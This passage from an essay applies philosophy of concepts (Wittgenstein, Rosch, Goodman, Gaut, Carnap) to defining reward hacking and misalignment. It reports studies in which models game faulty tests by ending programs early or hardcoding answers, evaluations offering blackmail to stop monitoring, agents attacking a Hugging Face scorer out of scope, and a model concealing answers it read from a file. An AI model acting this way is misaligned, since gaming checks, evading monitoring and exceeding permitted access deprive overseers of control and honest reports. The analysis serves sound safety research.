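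In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) provide the most direct evidence that reward hacking and broader misalignment can occur separately. They trained the language model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing in the expected answers. They then averaged its scores on evaluations of broader misbehaviour, including one where it could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system and another where it could frame a colleague.

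The results matched those of MacDiarmid and colleagues. Learning to hack made models more misaligned, unless the models were told in the training prompt that hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. With that prompt, the models still hacked, but their misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that had never hacked.

Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the same message in advance, using about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a way for developers to find and repair weaknesses. The model came to endorse this view, even when challenged. But after it learned to hack, it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents, with runs scoring 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36. The documents had made the model somewhat more willing to disrupt monitoring before it learned to hack, but the gap remained when they excluded the monitoring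 test. They suggest that the documents strengthened an association between hacking and misalignment instead of breaking it.

So models that hacked in the same environment differed greatly in how they behaved elsewhere. The link between reward hacking and wider misalignment is therefore causal, and training can weaken or strengthen it, so it shouldn't be part of either definition. The evidence on weakening the link is mixed, though. Jose and Stastny report that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from such prompts in the models they tested.

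It is also unclear whether the models with the permissive prompt were reward hacking. The prompt told them that their only goal was to pass the tests, so ending the program early was within their instructions, but it was still a hack relative to the problem the tests were supposed to check. Whether an action counts as a hack can therefore depend on which target it is judged against, even when the same researchers set both targets.

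Misalignment and reward hacking overlap most clearly in the attack on Hugging Face, where agents knowingly went out of scope to fool a scorer. In other cases, the overlap depends on whose wishes we consider. A sycophantic model exploits the developers' reward, but it may be giving a user the praise he wants. It is then misaligned with the developers but aligned with that user. It is a reward hacker either way, because only the developers set the reward.

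## Family resemblance and rival accounts of the two concepts

Each single definition missed some cases or included things that nobody would call misaligned. Wittgenstein thought that a search for a single definition would fail for many ordinary words. In *Philosophical Investigations*, he imagines a critic who complains that he has described many activities involving language but never said what makes them all language. Wittgenstein answers that they have no one thing in common, but are related in many different ways, and that people call them all "language" because of these relationships.

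Wittgenstein's main example is games, and he tells readers who are sure that games must share something to "look and see". Even a feature that two games seem to share can differ between them, as skill does between chess and tennis. He compares the concept to a thread, which can be strong although no single fibre runs through its whole length. He dismisses as playing with words the objection that games do have something in common because each has at least one of the features found among games.

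In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1970), the philosopher Nelson Goodman uses three discs to show how things can be linked without all sharing a feature. One disc is half red and half blue, another is half blue and half yellow, and the third is half yellow and half red. Any two share a colour, but no colour appears on all three.

Wittgenstein also claims that nobody has drawn a boundary around the word "game". We can draw one for a special purpose, but the word was usable before we did, just as people could measure in paces before anyone fixed a pace at 75 centimetres. An inexact instruction such as "Stand roughly there" can also be a good one.

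The claim about boundaries doesn't depend on the claim about common features, because a concept could have a common feature and still have blurred edges. For example, all tall people are tall because of their height, but there is no exact height at which tallness begins.

### Experiments on ordinary categories

Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, tested these ideas in six experiments. They began with six categories of 20 members each, ranging from typical members, such as a chair for furniture, to odd ones, such as a telephone. Each of 400 students saw one member from each category and had a minute and a half to list the attributes of each. An attribute scored one point for every member of the category that had it, and a member's family-resemblance score was the sum of its attributes' scores. If 14 of the 20 vehicles had wheels, for example, wheels would add 14 to the score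 of each vehicle that had them.

Other students had already rated how well each member fitted their idea of the category. The table compares those ratings with the family-resemblance scores.

| Category | Rank correlation of resemblance and typicality | Attributes shared by the five most typical members | Attributes shared by the five least typical |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Furniture | 0.88 | 13 | 2 |
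| Vehicle | 0.92 | 36 | 2 |
| Fruit | 0.85 | 16 | 0 |
| Weapon | 0.94 | 9 | 0 |
| Vegetable | 0.84 | 3 | 0 |
| Clothing | 0.91 | 21 | 0 |

In Rosch and Mervis's study, two of the six categories had no attribute that all 20 members shared, and the other four had only one each. Three of those four attributes, such as "you eat it" for fruit, were also true of many things outside the category. People who were told these results still felt sure that each category had many common attributes, even if they couldn't name one. The table suggests that this is because people think of the best examples, which do have a lot in common.

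Typical members also had less in common with neighbouring categories. The more typical of 15 pictures of cars, for example, shared fewer attributes with trucks, buses and motorcycles. To test whether overlap with the rest of a category can make a member seem typical, Rosch and Mervis invented categories of six letter strings, such as JXPHM, XPHMQ and PHMQB, in which no letter occurred in all six. Students averaged 2.8 errors on the strings that overlapped most with the rest of their category and 5.5 on those that overlapped least, and they rated the strings with the most overlap as more typical. When every string overlapped equally with the others, these differences disappeared.

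People can learn and use a category whose members have no common feature. But a word can still have a definition even if some of its instances are better examples than others. Rosch and Mervis say that their family resemblance principle applies whether or not a category has formal criteria. In a later experiment, Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found that people rated 3 a better example of an odd number than 447, although "odd number" has an exact definition.

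*Natural categories* (1978) provides more direct evidence of blurred boundaries. Thirty students judged category membership for 540 pairs, such as "apple" and "fruit", in two sessions. They agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't. They disagreed about intermediate items such as bookends, and often changed their own answers between sessions.

### Different results for the two concepts

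Reward hacking has blurred edges, but its clear cases seem to share a feature. With the boat, the sycophantic model and the replaced checker, a measure ranked some conduct above what people wanted, and the system exploited the difference. The padded letter and the robot that hides clutter from its camera are borderline cases. Researchers who sorted such examples twice might well treat the letter as the students treated bookends, but nobody seems to have tried this.

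Misalignment looks more like Wittgenstein's games. The CoinRun agent and the model trained on insecure code had no faulty measure to exploit, and the recommender may have done just what its owner wanted. Still, the CoinRun agent and the boat both applied skill to the wrong end, the boat and the sycophantic model both learned from a faulty score, and the sycophantic model and the recommender both gave people what they respond to.

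*AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, sorts most alignment failures into reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation. This is a reasonable way to organise a survey, but defining misalignment as "either reward hacking or goal misgeneralisation" would leave out the recommender. It would also be what Wittgenstein called playing with words, because it doesn't explain why the two belong together.

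However, links between cases are not enough to show that "misalignment" expresses one concept. The philosopher Maurice Mandelbaum (1965) makes a similar point about art in *Family Resemblances and Generalization concerning the Arts*. He observes that a dictionary lists the art of navigation and art in the sense of guile alongside the craft of the artist, and that family resemblances among such senses are easy to find, but they are still different senses. If "misaligned" means one thing to an engineer and another to a sociologist, the resemblances may explain how the word came to have both meanings, but they don't show that the two people are disagreeing about a single concept.

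Nobody seems to have defended a family-resemblance account of either AI concept by name. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) comes close. It draws on Wittgenstein to argue that a user and a model may apply different criteria when they both speak of "fairness", and that a model should give reasons when it changes its position, to reveal such differences. But it discusses value words used in conversation, not the concept of misalignment. Jha and colleagues defend a rival view, that "AI alignment" has several related meanings. A family-resemblance account would explain the experience behind the FAR.AI speaker's remark that "you kind of know it when you see it", but according to its title, the talk offers a new definition.

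### A common feature that doesn't show

Mandelbaum thought that Wittgenstein had looked for common features in the wrong place. Someone who lays out cards in piles and turns them over one by one may be playing solitaire or telling fortunes. The two look much alike, but only solitaire is a game. A wrestling match likewise resembles an angry fight between two boys. Visible resemblances can't explain why only one activity in each pair is a game, since both activities share them.

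Strangers can have the same chin and curly hair, but we speak literally of a family resemblance only when people are related. All members of a family therefore have something in common, their ancestry, which is not a facial feature. Mandelbaum suggests that the equivalent for games might be a purpose, such as absorbing players or spectators in something of no practical use. He claims only that games may share a feature of this kind, and says that we still have to look for it.

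A gap between measure and intention is a good candidate for the defining feature of reward hacking. Nobody could detect this gap just by watching the boat, because the same circling would have been a success if OpenAI had wanted a stunt boat.

Reward hacking requires both a gap between the measure and what it is meant to capture, and a system that exploits that gap. The gap alone isn't enough, because any usable measure leaves something out, whether or not a system exploits it. Mandelbaum's comparison can accommodate both conditions, since a family resemblance also requires two things, that people are related and that they look alike.

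The attack on Hugging Face is harder to fit, because the agents were trying to fool a stricter scorer than the real one. One can say they were trying to exploit a gap, as someone can try to pick a lock that turns out to be open.

Mandelbaum's suggestion helps much less with misalignment, because the CoinRun agent's reward had no such gap, and "departure from what someone wanted" means different things in different cases.

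*Mandelbaum*, an article in Portuguese on this dispute, argues that Mandelbaum wrongly took Wittgenstein to mean only directly exhibited properties and ignored Wittgenstein's distinction between seeing and seeing-as. A person can see the same drawing as a duck or as a rabbit, so what we notice in a thing depends partly on what we see it as. If this is right, Mandelbaum misread Wittgenstein, but games or reward hacks could still share a common relation.

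The philosopher Bernard Suits went further in *The Grasshopper* (1978) and offered a definition of playing a game. A player tries to bring about some state of affairs, uses only the means that the rules allow, and accepts rules that forbid more efficient means because they make the activity possible. In short, playing a game is a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer who only wanted the ball in the hole could carry it there. Wittgenstein's child throwing a ball at a wall is a possible counterexample, though a defender of Suits can say that the child is playing without playing a game. (Wittgenstein's German word, *Spiel*, covers both.)

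Even if Suits's definition of games succeeds, it shows only that games were a poor example of family resemblance. But Suits also distinguished cheats, who pursue a game's goal and ignore its rules, from triflers, who keep the rules and ignore the goal, and a single definition of reward hacking has to cover both. A model that reads the answer to a Wordle puzzle from a hidden file is a cheat, while the boat is a trifler if the goal was to finish the race.

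### Goodman's objection to resemblance

Goodman objects more generally that any two things share some property, so calling them alike is empty unless we also say how they are alike. Counting shared properties doesn't help, because if every possible grouping of things counts as a property, any two of n things share exactly 2ⁿ⁻² properties. By this count, every pair of the nine cases shares the same number, 128.

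Counting only important properties gives different numbers, but someone has to decide which properties are important. Suppose we score the nine cases by Rosch and Mervis's method, treating a clear "yes" to each of the six questions as an attribute. Each attribute a case has adds the number of cases that share it to the case's score. The boat has a faulty measure, as do six of the cases including itself, training on the measure (five cases) and competence (eight cases), so it scores 6 + 5 + 8, or 19. The CoinRun agent scores 13 and emergent misalignment 0. This would make the boat a typical case and emergent misalignment not a case at all. If the questions were about dishonesty or harmful advice instead, the boat would score 0.

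Goodman's example is luggage at an airport. The pilot cares about its weight and the passenger about its destination and owner, so they would group the same bags differently. Similarly, a developer who has to repair a reward would group failures differently from an auditor who has to decide whether to trust a model.

Mandelbaum credits Robert Richman with a related objection, that family resemblance explains how we extend a word to new things but not where we stop. For example, a payroll program that pays everyone twice resembles the CoinRun agent in several ways, but that doesn't settle whether the same term applies to both. A defender of Wittgenstein could reply that ordinary speakers manage without a stopping point, and that even Goodman allows similarity to be clear enough when the context is fixed. But someone compiling a register of incidents has to decide which cases to exclude.

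### Two stricter kinds of cluster

The philosopher Berys Gaut tried to make family resemblance more definite in his 2000 account of art. Helliwell, in *AI and the Cluster Account of Art*, traces the idea to Wittgenstein's discussion of proper names. A speaker may use "Moses" for the man who led the Israelites out of Egypt, was taken from the Nile as a child, and so on, without deciding in advance how much of this could turn out false. Gaut similarly lists criteria, such as being original or expressing emotion, that each count towards something being art.

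On Gaut's account, anything that meets all the criteria is art, and various smaller sets of criteria are also enough. No single criterion is necessary, but a work must meet some of them. Since the smaller sets need not overlap, two artworks might have no criterion in common. The one exception is that every artwork must be an artefact.

Gaut's account is stricter than family resemblance because its list settles which similarities matter. It is a claim about a concept, so the relevant evidence is how people apply the word. Experimenters could write short descriptions of AI behaviour, vary one feature at a time, and ask researchers whether each describes reward hacking. Gaut's account predicts that several combinations of the listed features would be enough and that no single one would be required. If researchers always withheld the term when measure and intention agreed, a gap between the two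 would be a necessary condition for reward hacking, as being an artefact is for art.

Such evidence matters because one can turn almost any failed definition into a cluster account by saying that its conditions merely count towards the concept. *clusters without cluster concepts* (2022) describes philosophers turning to clusters when they cannot find necessary and sufficient conditions, and argues that the cluster account of art is a mistake.

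Richard Boyd's account of property clusters is a claim about the world, because it requires a mechanism that keeps the features together. To support this account for misalignment, experimenters would have to find features that occur together more often than by chance, identify the cause, and show that changing the cause changes those features together. The account should also help them predict behaviours that nobody has yet tested.

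Training experiments provide some evidence that a shared mechanism links misaligned behaviours in language models, although the correlations between these behaviours vary greatly from one survey to another. Similar evidence for reward hacking would have to show that one mechanism changes sycophancy, tampering and the behaviours between them at the same time. No one has shown this for all six of RH-Detect's categories.

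Boyd's account can also separate things that look alike. Whales and sharks have similar shapes for different reasons, and biologists put them in different kinds. If a persona inside a language model causes the model's deception and sabotage, while the boat circles because circling earns reward, then on Boyd's account they belong to different kinds, even if people call both misaligned. Gaut's account could count both as misaligned, because it doesn't require a common cause.

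### A rule that counts criteria

Psychiatrists already use rules that resemble Gaut's clusters. The American Psychiatric Association's manual, DSM-5, lists nine criteria for borderline personality disorder and requires at least five. The number of combinations that qualify is

126 + 84 + 36 + 9 + 1 = 256,

where the terms are the ways of meeting exactly five, six, seven, eight and nine criteria.

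Two patients who each meet five of the nine criteria must share at least one, but may share only one. One patient might make frantic efforts to avoid abandonment and have unstable relationships, an unstable self-image, impulsive habits and repeated self-harm. Another might have repeated self-harm, rapid mood changes, chronic emptiness, intense anger and brief paranoia under stress. The manual also requires a lasting pattern of instability and impulsivity that began by early adulthood, so the diagnosis doesn't depend on the count alone.

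A similar rule for reward hacking might require a case to meet four of seven criteria. The table applies this invented rule to the boat and to the replaced checker in Countdown-Code.

| Criterion | Boat | Replaced checker |
|---|---|---|
| The conduct scores well on a measure | Yes | Yes |
| It fails to do what the people who set the measure wanted | Yes | Yes |
| Developers trained the system on that measure | Yes | Unknown |
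| The system uses a loophole that an ordinary attempt would not need | Yes | Yes |
| It alters the measuring | No | Yes |
| Instructions or its own reasoning mark the conduct as unwanted | No | Unknown |
| It conceals what it did | No | Unknown |
| Criteria met | 4 | At least 4 |

Both cases qualify under the rule. A register's editors could count the checker without knowing what OpenAI had rewarded in training, which outsiders seldom know, and could count the boat even though it altered nothing. They would also have to record which criteria each incident met, so that readers could see what kind of case it was.

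But 64 combinations qualify, including some strange ones. Suppose a model does its task well, then uses a bug to get into the grading program, lowers its own grade against instructions and deletes the record. This case meets the last four criteria, so the rule counts it, even though the model reduced its own reward and the case has only the loophole in common with the boat.

The threshold also causes problems. Suppose a finished model, never trained on Wordle, reads the answer from a file and enters it. This meets three criteria, which is too few to count, but it would count if the model also invented a few plausible guesses to cover it up. Now suppose two companies each have 100 incidents without invented guesses, and in every one the model's private reasoning includes the remark that this is cheating. If only one company publishes the reasoning, the register will show 100 incidents for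 that company and none for the other, so the company would look worse for being more open.

Requiring the first two criteria and at least two of the other five would exclude the model that lowered its own mark. It would also reduce the qualifying combinations from 64 to 26, and any two qualifying incidents would share at least the first two criteria. This rule is better, but it works by restoring a common feature, the gap between measure and intention. It also excludes the break-in at Hugging Face, which earned no points. Incident counts would be more useful if they listed the criteria each incident met instead of giving a single total, since the boat and the checker need different fixes.

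### Different definitions for different purposes

Carnap's method of explication starts from the purpose of the new concept. He asked that the concept be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most uses, exact, fruitful (for example, by leading to general laws), and as simple as the other three criteria allow.

None of the three definitions compared here is best for every purpose. Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackability is very exact and fruitful, since it led to a theorem about nearly all proxies. But it is far from ordinary use, because it applies to a game's score even if the agent wins every race. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition is closer to ordinary use and led to a practical penalty, but it is more complicated. METR's working definition of cheating is the least exact of the three, but a tester can apply it without access to training.

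On the pluralist view, a person proving theorems, a tester and the editor of an incident register may each be right to define reward hacking differently. Pluralists can still criticise a definition for failing at its stated purpose, or criticise the purpose itself. For example, if a company counted only harmful incidents so that it had fewer to report, the definition would serve its purpose well, but pluralists could object to that purpose.

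Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* gives a good example of a definition made for a purpose. It concerns superintelligent AI, meaning systems vastly better than people at almost any cognitive task. On Carlsmith's definition, we fail if there is a "loss of control", in which AI systems seize power in ways neither users nor designers intended and become the dominant actors on the planet. We solve the problem if we avoid this, gain access to the main benefits of superintelligence, build superintelligent agents, and become able to draw out their main beneficial abilities safely.

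He also names other ways of not failing. He calls the problem "avoided" if nobody builds superintelligent agents, and "handled" if we build them but can use them safely only for limited tasks, such as mathematical research.

Carlsmith deliberately chose a definition that doesn't require methods to work for the most powerful AI possible, keep up with extremely reckless competitors, or keep people safe forever. A developer could even solve the problem in his sense when another developer's AI is already out of control and it is too late to stop that AI. He admits that solving a problem and then failing at it sounds strange, but he accepts this because his main aim is to get safe, superintelligent help with whatever comes next.

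Very few of the earlier cases fit his terms. He says that an AI has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for example by acquiring unauthorised resources. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit this description, though they came nowhere near a loss of control. The boat, the CoinRun agent and the recommender don't fit it.

The standard objection to explication is that it changes the subject. P. F. Strawson compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the workings of the human heart. Similarly, telling someone who asks whether a recommender system is misaligned that it isn't seeking power answers a different question.

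Carnap replied that everyday language is like a pocketknife, useful for a hundred jobs, but that some jobs need a special tool. *Philosophical Investigations* supports a middle position. Wittgenstein says that if one person draws a sharp boundary where another had none, their concepts are different but related, as a sharp picture can be related to a blurred one. He adds that when the colours in the blurred picture run together, many different sharp pictures would fit it equally well, and that anyone who looks for definitions in ethics or aesthetics is in this position.

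"Reward hacking" is vague only at its edges, so its explications can differ and still share a recognisable core. "Misalignment" comes closer to having no such core, partly because people disagree about whose wishes count. The objection therefore has more force against a single explication of misalignment. Carlsmith avoids most of it by stating his purpose and the standards he has left out. The objection would apply to a company that announced it had "solved alignment" in his sense and let its users believe that its recommender had improved.
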